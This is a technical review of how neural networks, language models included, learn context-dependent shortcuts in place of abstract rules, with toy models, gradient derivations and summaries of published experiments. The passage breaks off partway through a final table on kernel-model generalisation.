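# Context-dependent memorisation and the out-of-distribution failure of abstract rules in neural networks

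## What it means to learn a rule, and how context can imitate it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, many of them adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers supply examples with correct answers rather than writing in the rule the network should follow, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match. This method can hide a failure called context-dependent memorisation, in which the network answers every training example correctly because it has stored what usually surrounds a symbol, but answers incorrectly when the surroundings change.

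The failure is easiest to see with abstract rules. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (2022) counts a rule as abstract if it "does not refer to specific input identities". One such rule is "the third item repeats the first", which fits both "dog, cat, dog" and "7, 4, 7". A person who understands it can apply it to words they have never seen. By contrast, "the capital of France is Paris" is a fact about two particular things, and knowing other countries' capitals does not help anyone work it out. A network has to memorise a fact like that, but memorising becomes a problem when there is a rule to learn.

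### Symbols, vectors and prediction errors

A symbol is any unit that reaches the network as a separate item, such as a letter, a digit or a word. Because the network can calculate only with numbers, it stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each symbol, called the symbol's embedding. The network combines this vector with the vectors of other symbols in the input to produce a hidden state, a new vector that encodes the symbol and some information about its surroundings. Embeddings and hidden states are both representations. The target symbol is the one the rule operates on in a given example. Everything else that reaches the network with it is context, including neighbouring symbols, position, the background of a picture and earlier text.

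*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual training procedure. The network starts with random parameters and makes a prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the network's predictions, so two networks that give the same answers with the same confidence have the same loss, even if they arrived at those answers in different ways.

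### The middle-symbol example

Suppose the rule is "output the middle symbol" and the two training strings are m k n, for which the correct answer is k, and p j q, for which it is j. In the training data, k always stands between m and n, and j always stands between p and q.

One network learns the rule, while another stores two associations: the frame m_n gives k, and the frame p_q gives j. The second network could ignore the middle position. Both score 100% on the training data. They also score 100% on any fresh test drawn by the same process, called an in-distribution test, because that process never produces any other string. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples drawn by a changed process, and here there are three simple ways to change it.

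| Test | Input | Network that learned the rule | Network that stored the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar string | m k n | k | k |
| Frame removed | k | k | a guess: no frame to go by |
| New symbol | m x n | x | k |
| Crossed frame | p k q | k | j |

The three inputs other than the familiar string can separate the two networks, but they are not equally good evidence. Training never included a string of one symbol, so a network might fail on a lone k because of its length, even if it handles the middle of a longer string correctly. A network might also fail on the new symbol x because training never adjusted the numbers that belong to x. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) gives this reason for an early network's failure on unseen words in a 1999 task, known from experiments with infants, that used patterns such as "wo fe wo". The wrong output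 helps to identify the cause, which is probably the frame if the network outputs k and the untrained numbers if it outputs something arbitrary.

The crossed frame avoids both difficulties. Every symbol in p k q is in a position it also had in training, and only the pairing of symbol and frame is new. The rule gives k and the stored frame gives j, so an answer of j shows that the network relied on the frame. A network could still answer k without having the rule, by storing a list of symbols without frames ("k gives k, j gives j"). That list has no entry for x, so a network that answers x to m x n cannot be relying on it or on a list of frames. If the network gets m x n wrong, its answer to the crossed frame helps to show whether it was relying on the frame.

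*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same design to robot controllers instead of toy strings. The controllers receive an instruction in words and a picture of the scene, and in training an irrelevant visual cue accompanied each task. The in-distribution test keeps these pairings, while the OOD test pairs each task with a different task's cue. This allows researchers to measure the shortcut rate, which is how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue.

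What makes the frame usable as a substitute is a statistical dependence, and it is easy to write down. Call the relevant part of the input u and the irrelevant part v. According to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), a network can come to rely on v when the two are not independent in the training data:

p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v)

In the example, u is the middle symbol and v is the frame. If the two strings are equally common, k appears in the frame m_n in half of all examples, so the left side is 1/2. Half of the middle symbols are k and half of the frames are m_n, so the right side is 1/4. The frame therefore determines the middle symbol in this data. If the training data also contained m j n and p k q, with all four strings equally common, both sides would equal 1/4 and the frame would not help predict the middle symbol.

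### Shortcuts, and who decides what the rule was

The stored frames are a shortcut in the sense Geirhos and colleagues gave the word in 2020. They sorted decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests but fails when the distribution changes, while the intended solution still works. Geirhos and colleagues noted that the phenomenon was already known, and they drew together earlier work that had described it under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

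Their definition depends on the word "intended", and they say that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The middle-symbol example has the same problem. "Output the middle symbol" and "output the second symbol" agree on every three-symbol string, including the crossed one, but they differ on the five-symbol string a m k n b, where the middle symbol is k and the second is m. A network that outputs m is wrong only because somebody meant "middle", and it could not have learned that from the training data.

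Researchers have tried to define a shortcut without referring to anyone's intentions, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a predictor that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. The agreement requirement fits the subject of this report because it means that the training data alone cannot distinguish the shortcut from the rule. The brevity requirement fits less well. A list of frames grows with every frame added to the data, while "output the middle symbol" stays the same length, so the list could count as a shortcut only while there are few frames. In what follows, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution and fails when an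 incidental regularity of that distribution breaks.

### Neighbours, roles and positions

The frames m_n and p_q tie a symbol to its neighbours. The best-known example of this kind of tie is in image recognition. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass becomes a good predictor of the label "cow". Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

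Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can form the same association between a subject and the sentence around it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained the OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own grammatical frame. Facts about countries, for example, always took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The frames were deliberately bland so that their wording would not hint at the subject area. The researchers then swapped the frames, for example by putting a country into the one used for musical or literary genres. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest instruction-tuned model, which has one billion parameters, and from 0.94 to 0.40 in a model thirteen times larger, so greater size did not help in this range. When they kept the familiar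 frame but replaced words with their opposites, which ruins the meaning, the smallest model still scored 0.90. The models relied heavily on the grammar of the sentence, but not entirely, since about four in ten answers were still correct after the frames were swapped.

A symbol can also become tied to a role, the place it fills in a rule. In the pattern ABA, the role A belongs to whatever comes first and third. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to read one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, followed by two new symbols, and to complete the pattern. If the example is "dog cat dog" and the new symbols are "sun map", the answer is "sun". In some of their training sets, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network can then identify the pattern from the third symbol alone,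 without comparing it with the first two, because an A symbol in that position means ABA and a B symbol means ABB.

In-distribution accuracy stayed near the maximum with these training sets, so it showed no sign of a problem. Li and Webb then swapped the two lists but kept the rule the same. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed after the swap, while those with a much larger vocabulary handled it, even though every symbol had had a fixed role in training. Networks therefore do not always learn a shortcut that is available to them.

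A symbol can also become tied to a third thing, its position. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes.

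The equivalent in sequences is a network that can find a symbol only at the positions where it found symbols in training. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained networks to copy the item a fixed distance before the end of strings of 8 to 16 items. A network with a separate learned vector for each absolute position scored 1.00 at the trained lengths but about 0.07 on longer strings, where guessing would give 0.05. A network that encoded the distance between items still followed the rule on longer strings, scoring 0.83 at length 48 in the simplest version of the task. Singh and colleagues drew the items at random, so neighbouring items carried no information and the difference between the networks is due to how they encoded position.

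Real tasks seldom separate the associations so neatly. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, a single-author preprint, Yudin (2026) trained a small network to add two numbers written as text and give the remainder after division by 97. It scored 96.8% on pairs of numbers absent from training, so it had not just stored a table of sums. It scored 99.0% when the sum was at the very start of the text, but 0.7% when the sum was pushed eight characters to the right, which is no better than guessing among 97 answers. Inside unfamiliar sentences it scored 1.2%. Yudin attributes the drop after eight characters to the change in position. But he moved the sum by putting filler text in front of it, and this network had never seen filler in training, so the text around the sum changed along with its position. Whichever change caused the drop, the network had learned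 something very like addition but could carry it out only in familiar surroundings, which shows that a network can learn a rule and still depend on context.

### When memorising and using context are right

A network can also memorise and use a rule at the same time. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small networks on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and falsified 5% of the answers, for example giving 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training the network reproduced the false answers and still added correctly on new numbers. Early in training it had given the correct first digit for almost all of the falsified sums, although it had never been trained on those correct answers, and only later replaced them with the false ones. Even then, the network still added first and then overwrote the result. When Du and colleagues decoded the hidden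 states halfway through the calculation, they found the correct first digit in about 50% of the falsified cases and the memorised one in about 10%. One layer later the figures were about 0% and 100%.

The division is less clear in a larger model, where it is a matter of degree. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weights of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model into components and ranked them by how sharply the model's error responds, on average, to a change in each. At one layer, the lower-ranked half responded 23.1% more strongly to passages that the model recites word for word than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Removing low-ranked components suppressed recitation and largely spared logical reasoning, but it damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts.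 Since arithmetic follows rules, this suggests that a rule-based task may still depend on narrow, specialised mechanisms inside a model.

Tasks often require memorisation. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of English verbs, where "jump" becomes "jumped" by rule but "went" has to be learned by heart. In the paper's mathematical model, a share ε of the training labels is random and the remaining 1 − ε follows a rule. The learner must get both kinds right without being told which labels are which. A single predictor with enough surplus parameters can do this, but penalising large weights can improve its performance on the rule while weakening its recall of the exceptions.

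Relying on context is a mistake only when the rule does not depend on it. A reader needs the words around "bank" to tell whether it means a riverside or a lender. If the rule of the running example were "output the middle symbol in the frame m_n and the last symbol in the frame p_q", then p k q should give q, and a network that ignored the frame would be wrong. People also rely on context, and recognise objects faster in the places where they expect them. But Geirhos and colleagues say that human judgements suffer much less than those of networks when the expected surroundings are missing.

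## How surrounding material enters the representation of a symbol

Ordinary training tends to put the frame of m and n into the numbers that represent k, although nothing in the middle-symbol example requires this. Training moves k's embedding, which is the same wherever k appears, towards values that help predict k's usual neighbours. The network also computes a new hidden state for k for each input, which incorporates information about the other items in that input.

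### A constant neighbour and the embedding

A few lines of calculus, an illustration rather than a published result, show how the embedding changes. Take the simplest network that predicts the next item. Each symbol w has an embedding e_w, and each candidate next item j has an output vector u_j. The score of j after w is the dot product u_j · e_w (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

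p(j | w) = exp(u_j · e_w) / Σ_i exp(u_i · e_w)

If the item that really follows is c, the usual loss is L = −log p(c | w). Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as e_w changes, is

∂L/∂e_w = Σ_j p(j | w) u_j − u_c

The optimiser steps the other way, by a small amount η:

change in e_w = η [u_c − Σ_j p(j | w) u_j]

The embedding therefore moves towards the output vector of the item that came, and away from the average of the items the network expected.

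Now suppose that n always follows k. The bracket then simplifies to

(1 − p(n | k)) × (u_n − ū)

where ū is the average output vector of the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The first factor only sets the size of the step. It shrinks as the prediction improves, but it never changes sign, so every occurrence of k pushes e_k towards u_n. The pushes are nearly the same rather than identical, because ū shifts as training goes on and the output vectors are also changing. Pushes that all agree add up fast, which is part of the reason why networks learn context sooner than the rule.

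When n and q are the only candidates and the output vectors are fixed, each symbol's embedding always moves in the same direction. In the strings m k n and p j q, each appearance of k moves its embedding along u_n − u_q. The step is η/2 times that difference when the network gives n and q equal probability, and η/10 times it once p(n | k) reaches 0.9. Each appearance of j moves j's embedding in the opposite direction. We can read the symbol that follows k from the trained vectors, because e_k · (u_n − u_q) equals the log odds of n against q.

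If the training data also contained p k q and m j n, equally often, the pushes on e_k would cancel on average, and the embedding would contain no information about which neighbour comes next. By the same algebra, the left neighbour affects the output vector of k, which moves towards e_m when k follows m. If a network uses a single vector as both the embedding and the output vector of a symbol, that vector stores information about both neighbours.

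### Hidden states in recurrent networks

An embedding can hold only an average over all the places where a symbol has appeared. A hidden state can differ from one place to the next. The simple recurrent network, which the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman introduced in 1990, reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its previous hidden state back in along with the new item:

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

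Here x_t encodes the current item, W and U are weight matrices, and f is a function that keeps the values within bounds. W x_t is the same whether k follows m or p, but U h_{t−1} differs. Unless training makes U cancel this difference, k has different codes after m and after p, and longer histories add more codes.

Context in a representation can also help a network use a word correctly in a new position. Elman (1998) wrote *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* partly in reply to the psychologist Gary Marcus. He trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. In one set of 1,000 sentences, "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 5,000 training trials, the network still followed the raw statistics. Given "the girl talks to", it predicted other words for people far more strongly than "boy".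 After 10,000 trials, it predicted "boy" there as well.

Elman attributed the change to the contexts in which the word had appeared. "Boy" had never been the subject of verbs reserved for animals, but like "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", it had been the subject of "eat" and "give". Its hidden code had come to resemble the codes of those three words, so what the network had learned about them also applied to "boy". The words' input codes did not resemble one another, so the similarity can only have come from context.

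The same tendency that ties k to n therefore also groups words into kinds. Which outcome occurs depends on how much the contexts overlap. "Boy" shared most of its contexts with other words, while k and j in the toy strings share none. Elman added that if "boy" were frequent everywhere except in one position, the network would be less likely to extend it to that position.

### Irrelevant context and the scale of the starting weights

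A recurrent network may also receive context that is irrelevant to the task. Gupta and Taylor (2026), in *Lumping or Splitting*, trained small recurrent networks to predict the next key press in a fixed sequence of eight, drawn from four keys. Two extra input numbers marked the context as "maze" or "melody". The sequence was the same in both contexts, so the marker did not help predict the next press. The researchers trained some networks without any context, some with one, and some with the two alternating.

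The researchers also varied the scale of the random initial weights, setting it to 0.02 in some networks and 0.5 in others. All the networks learned the sequence. Switching the context hardly changed performance in the networks with small initial weights, but each switch disrupted performance in those with large ones, even though the next key to predict was the same as before. Gupta and Taylor measured this disruption as the change in performance between consecutive blocks, in standardised units. It was 0.46 units greater in the networks with the larger initial weights (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.75).

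The hidden states of the large-scale networks traced two separate paths, one per context, while in the small-scale networks the two paths largely overlapped. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the statistical test of whether context affected the two kinds of network differently showed only a trend (p = 0.09).

The difference in the input weights was much clearer. Context accounted for a larger share of the total weight in the large-scale networks, and the starting scale explained most of the variation in that share (partial η² = 0.88). This difference must have arisen in training, because multiplying every starting weight by 25 leaves the share unchanged. But the large-scale networks need not have learned to use the context. They may have kept their random initial context weights while the small-scale networks built up their key weights from almost nothing.

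For the human comparison, Gupta and Taylor recruited 111 people online and excluded three. Participants typed an eight-key sequence with the left hand, in ten blocks of ten repetitions. One group saw plain letters, a second steered a character through a maze, a third played notes from a scrolling score, and a fourth alternated between maze and melody. The alternating group was slower overall than the others (p = 0.002), though the finger movements were the same. Switches disrupted this group more than they disrupted the small-scale networks, by 0.37 units (interval 0.08 to 0.65), but its disruption did not differ reliably from that of the large-scale networks.

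That match is only suggestive, because the human measure was typing time and the network measure was prediction loss. People can also slow down when they switch between displays without having two separate memories of the sequence, and Gupta and Taylor acknowledge that they do not know what in a person would correspond to the scale of the starting weights. The result is firmer for networks, where the same data and design can produce either a representation that includes an irrelevant context or one that mostly leaves it out.

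### Attention and the merging of word pieces

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no running state to carry the past forward. It keeps one vector for every position and passes all of them through a stack of layers. In each layer a step called attention adds information from other positions:

h_i ← h_i + Σ_j a_ij V h_j

The weight a_ij sets how much position i takes from position j, and the learned table V determines what it takes. A small feed-forward network (MLP) then transforms each vector separately, so information about m can enter the vector of k only through attention. In a language model that processes text from left to right, j can only be i or an earlier position, so the vector of k can include information about m but not n.

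This copying is easy to observe in word fragments. Language models divide text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and a fragment often means nothing until the model combines it with its neighbours. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some aspects of this merging can be seen in a model's weights without running the model. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 (a seven-billion-parameter model) stores as single tokens into fragments, to compare the vector at the last fragment with the model's own vector for the intact word.

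The fragment "or" ends both "po|or" and "err|or", but the model reconstructed "poor" well from its pieces (a similarity of 0.91) and "error" badly (0.48). Busigin and Pinter then ran the model on "err|or" and replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the one from the run on "po|or". Over 6,409 such pairs, replacing this one vector moved the result 53% of the way to the other word. The model therefore represented "or" differently in the two words, and much of the difference came from attention.

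Attention copies in the neighbouring piece, and the MLP combines it with what is already in the representation. Pairs that share their first piece isolate the MLP's role. With "fo|lder" and "fo|od", swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention was copying the same "fo" in both cases, while swapping the MLP output closed 53%.

Neighbouring words have a much weaker effect at this stage than pieces of the same word. On a measure suited to both cases, the attention swap closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". Busigin and Pinter found the two-step process in all twelve models they examined. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each absolute position. Their method compares each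 split word with a single-token version of it, so it cannot show that words that are always split go through the same process.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines words that are split into several tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, none of which is related to north or east. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a hidden state which token is at that position or near it. The probes kept working well through the early layers on most tokens, but on the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", they quickly lost the ability to identify the preceding token and even the current one. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it builds a representation of the whole word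 or name.

They saw the effect in Llama 2 and Llama 3 but did not test whether it grows with a word's frequency, so the idea that common words fuse more completely is an assumption. The pattern is also too unreliable for detecting fused units. When they used it to find such units in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences found in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, against about 5% in Llama 3, and the method missed nearly all of the multi-token words and names.

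When a piece of a word fades from the vector at the word's last position, the network still has a vector at the piece's own position. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models use both positions. Some attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) copy text one token at a time, while others attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word.

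Disabling the heads that copy single tokens left Llama 2 unable to repeat strings of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. When asked to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased. Disabling the whole-word heads damaged translation but left verbatim copying intact. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia were less clear.

A rule about individual symbols needs the token-by-token route. If a model had fused m k n into a single unit, the middle symbol would be hard to recover from the vector at n, but the model could still recover it from the vector at k.

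### A familiar symbol in an unfamiliar place

Suppose a network trained on the strings "m k n" and "p j q" must predict what follows "p k". In training, k was always followed by n, but strings that began with p always ended in q. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied such conflicts in small language models, with inputs such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared the models' predictions with those of two simple predictors, a local one that uses only the last word and a global one that uses only the words before it.

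The local predictor matched the models well in English and in artificial languages, but poorly in Finnish and Chinese, where the global predictor did better. Bau and Andreas built the artificial languages so that the last symbol and the earlier ones were about equally useful, so the greater reliance on the last symbol there must have come from the networks and not from the data. They could not explain the differences between the natural languages by word order or by how much words change their form.

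A mixture of the two predictors usually fitted better than either, and the best mixture was log-linear:

log p = λ₁ log p_global + λ₂ log p_local − log Z

The two λs set the weight of each source, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a candidate does well only if both sources allow it. Some invented numbers show the effect, with both weights set to ½:

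| Candidate | Local | Global | Plain average | Log-linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.395 | 0.41 |

B ranks first in the mixture but not in either source. In a crossed test, a network's answer can therefore be a compromise that neither the symbol nor the frame would produce alone.

The mixtures had only a small advantage over a plain average, and Bau and Andreas chose the weights on the same examples they used to score the fit, which somewhat favours the mixtures. They also proved that a softmax predictor with separate features for the last word and the earlier words should behave in roughly this way, but the proof assumes that either source alone predicts almost as well as both together. The models were tiny by present standards (the English ones were trained on 20,000 sentences), so their balance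 between the two sources is weak evidence about current systems.

Noise during training shifted that balance slightly. Randomly replacing input words made the models' predictions more global, and randomly blanking parts of their hidden states made them more local. In the natural languages, however, replacing words also brought predictions closer to plain word frequencies, so it may simply have made the models less sensitive to all context.

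### Memorised passages and the text before them

A model's recall of a whole passage, like its representation of a single symbol, can depend on the surrounding text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text. They gave each model the opening of a passage and measured the probability it assigned to the exact next 32 tokens, with the opening alone, with a related document before it, and with an unrelated document before it. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was above about one in nine million (a natural logarithm of −16). This threshold is generous, but it still requires an average probability above about 0.61 per token.

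Few passages passed. For Llama 3, 116 did so with an opening of 32 tokens and 659 with an opening of 128. The overlap between the passages extractable with no document and those extractable with a related one, as a share of all that were extractable in either condition, rose with the length of the opening:

| Model | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.715 | 0.880 | 0.912 |
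| OLMo-2 (7B) | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| Falcon (7B) | 0.725 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

The passages that changed status were mostly near the threshold, while strongly memorised ones tended to stay extractable whatever text came before them. This is partly a result of the measure, since a passage far above the threshold can lose a lot of probability without crossing it. In one of the exceptions, Llama 3 assigned a passage of website boilerplate a log-probability of −2.9 (about 6%) on its own and −49.6 after a seemingly unrelated forum post about plotting statistics.

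Added context sometimes helped extraction. The opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" did not elicit the next lines on their own (−21.2), but they did after retrieved text that began with a question about a word for someone who loves silence (−8.8). Added documents suppressed more passages than they made extractable, so a lower total can hide passages that are extractable only with added context.

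Satvaty and colleagues always kept the opening of a passage, which is also context for what follows. When they put a chat marker between the opening and the continuation, measured memorisation fell sharply in all three models. A model's recall of a passage can therefore survive a change in the preceding document and still depend on the words immediately before the continuation.

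## Why training uses context before the rule

A network's representation of k can contain information about the frame m_n that doesn't affect the network's answers. Training usually makes the network use this information, because using the frame and the symbol together reduces the error faster than using the symbol alone. A model with two adjustable weights is enough to show why.

### A model with two weights

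The calculation in this part is original, not a published result. Let t be the middle symbol, +1 for k and −1 for j, and let c be the frame, +1 for m_n and −1 for p_q. The two symbols are equally common, and the correct answer is y = t. In a share p of the training examples the frame agrees with the symbol, and in the rest it is crossed. The model's output is

f = a t + b c

Both weights start at zero. A model that has learned the rule and ignores the frame has a = 1 and b = 0. Training reduces half the mean squared error, L = ½ E[(f − y)²], where E is the average over the training examples. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the weights change at these rates:

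da/dT = (1 − a) − (2p − 1) b

db/dT = (2p − 1)(1 − a) − b

T is training time, the number of steps multiplied by their size. Adding the two equations gives one for a + b, the output on agreeing examples. Subtracting them gives one for a − b, the output on crossed examples. In units of the correct answer, the solutions are

agreeing: 1 − exp(−2pT)

crossed: 1 − exp(−2(1 − p)T)

With p = 0.99, the first output grows 99 times as fast as the second:

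| Training time T | Output, agreeing | Output, crossed | Symbol weight a | Frame weight b | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.02% |

At first the two weights grow almost equally, since the frame predicts the answer nearly as well as the symbol does. By T = 10 the agreeing examples have no error left to correct. Only the crossed examples, which make up 1% of the data, still push the model towards the rule, so the push is weak. If p = 1 there is no push, so both weights settle at ½ and the crossed output stays at 0 however long training lasts.

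So far the frame and the symbol have had equally strong signals, but the context is often stronger, as when grass fills most of a photograph of a cow. Suppose the frame's signal is s times as strong as the symbol's, so that the output is a t + b s c. When p = 1, many pairs of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient flow from zero reaches the pair with the smallest a² + b². With these weights, the symbol contributes 1/(1 + s²) of the answer and the frame contributes the rest. For s = 2, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8. The output is therefore 0.2 with the frame removed and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 with it crossed, which is the answer for the other symbol.

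When a strong frame has a few exceptions, the network learns a shortcut first and the rule later. For s = 2 and p = 0.99, the crossed output falls to about −0.55 by T = 0.8, turns positive at about T = 15 and reaches 0.93 at T = 100.

The model leaves out a lot. It has no hidden layer, so it cannot form new representations, and it has only two symbols, so we cannot use it to study a third. It cannot compare two symbols, which a network must do to tell ABA from ABB. It also cannot memorise a single example, because it cannot distinguish between crossed examples with the same symbol. Published work has studied several of these missing parts.

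### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the two-weight model, the frame gains from being reliable and strong. A network with hidden units also tends to prefer whichever input needs the simpler decision. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave "simple" an exact meaning: the fewest straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as that input allows. One threshold is enough if all positive examples lie on one side. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces. (A related argument measures simplicity by the length of a predictor's description.)

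Shah and colleagues built data in which one simple input, split by a single threshold, and many banded inputs each determined the label completely. They trained several kinds of network on these data. Scrambling the simple input then reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the banded inputs had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the banded inputs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the researchers removed the simple one.

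The preference persisted in another dataset, where the simple input could classify only 95% of examples correctly and each banded input could classify all of them. The networks still used only the simple input and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training examples, more than the simple input allows, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that input misclassifies. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not remove the preference, though Shah and colleagues noted that this does not rule out a setting that would.

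These datasets were artificial, partly because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Gradient starvation explains how an input that the network learns quickly can stop it from learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. The mechanism is easiest to see in the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. With two classes, y = ±1, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y f)), and its gradient with respect to the output f has size

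1 / (1 + exp(y f))

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when f = 0. Once the frame alone has raised y f to 5, it is about 0.007, or 75 times smaller. Every update to the weights that could learn the symbol is multiplied by this factor, so those weights hardly change.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, for two coupled features, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its parameters. The paper also trains a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout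 and a different optimiser all failed to make it use the vertical coordinate. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights succeeded, because it keeps the network from producing outputs so large from the horizontal coordinate alone that the gradient vanishes.

Gradient starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is equally reliable in the test data, because not learning the weaker features keeps the network from overfitting to them.

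*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the true label and found that a stronger correlation made the shortcut easier to learn, as in the two-weight model. It also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a set of mostly land-bird photographs, the network began by giving every picture the same answer.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a rule that the two-weight model cannot express. XOR gives one answer if two inputs match and another if they differ, so deciding whether the third symbol repeats the first has the same structure. The paper proves that a spurious feature competes with the XOR signal during training and eventually suppresses it. It also proves that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

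### What a network can add up, and what it stores whole

Neither account covers pairings of symbol and frame that were absent from training. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyse such pairings for kernel models. A kernel model keeps its representation fixed and trains only the final weights, so its output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights behave approximately like kernel models.

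Suppose that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For an input made of a symbol and a frame, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output on a training example has the form

f = f₁(symbol) + f₂(frame) + f₁₂(symbol and frame together)

The last term can store any answer for any pair, so the model can fit every training set. A new pairing has no stored term, so its output is only f₁ + f₂. The model therefore cannot extend a rule to new pairings unless the rule is a sum of separate contributions. "Output the middle symbol" is such a rule, because the frame's contribution can be zero. Equivalence between two items cannot be written as such a sum, so a kernel model that has learned that A matches B and B matches C cannot infer that A matches C.

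Training can distort even a rule that passes. Training from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these usually produce part of the answer from the separate terms and part from the stored pair, f₁₂. When the pairing is new, the part from f₁₂ is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. Its size depends on S, the share of the representation that encodes each component by itself. With two components, S is at most ½, and at that value none of the representation encodes pairs.

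In the first of their two small examples, the frame never changes during training (m k n and m j n) and the test uses a new frame (p k q and p j q). The second trains on m k n, m j n and p k q and tests on p j q. In this second case the frame is a shortcut: "m_n means j, p_q means k" is right for two of the three training strings, and the model can memorise the third. The formulas give the strength of the correct answer on the test, where 1 is its strength in training:

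| S | New frame: S/(1 − S) | Held-out pairing: 2S²/(1 − 2S²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

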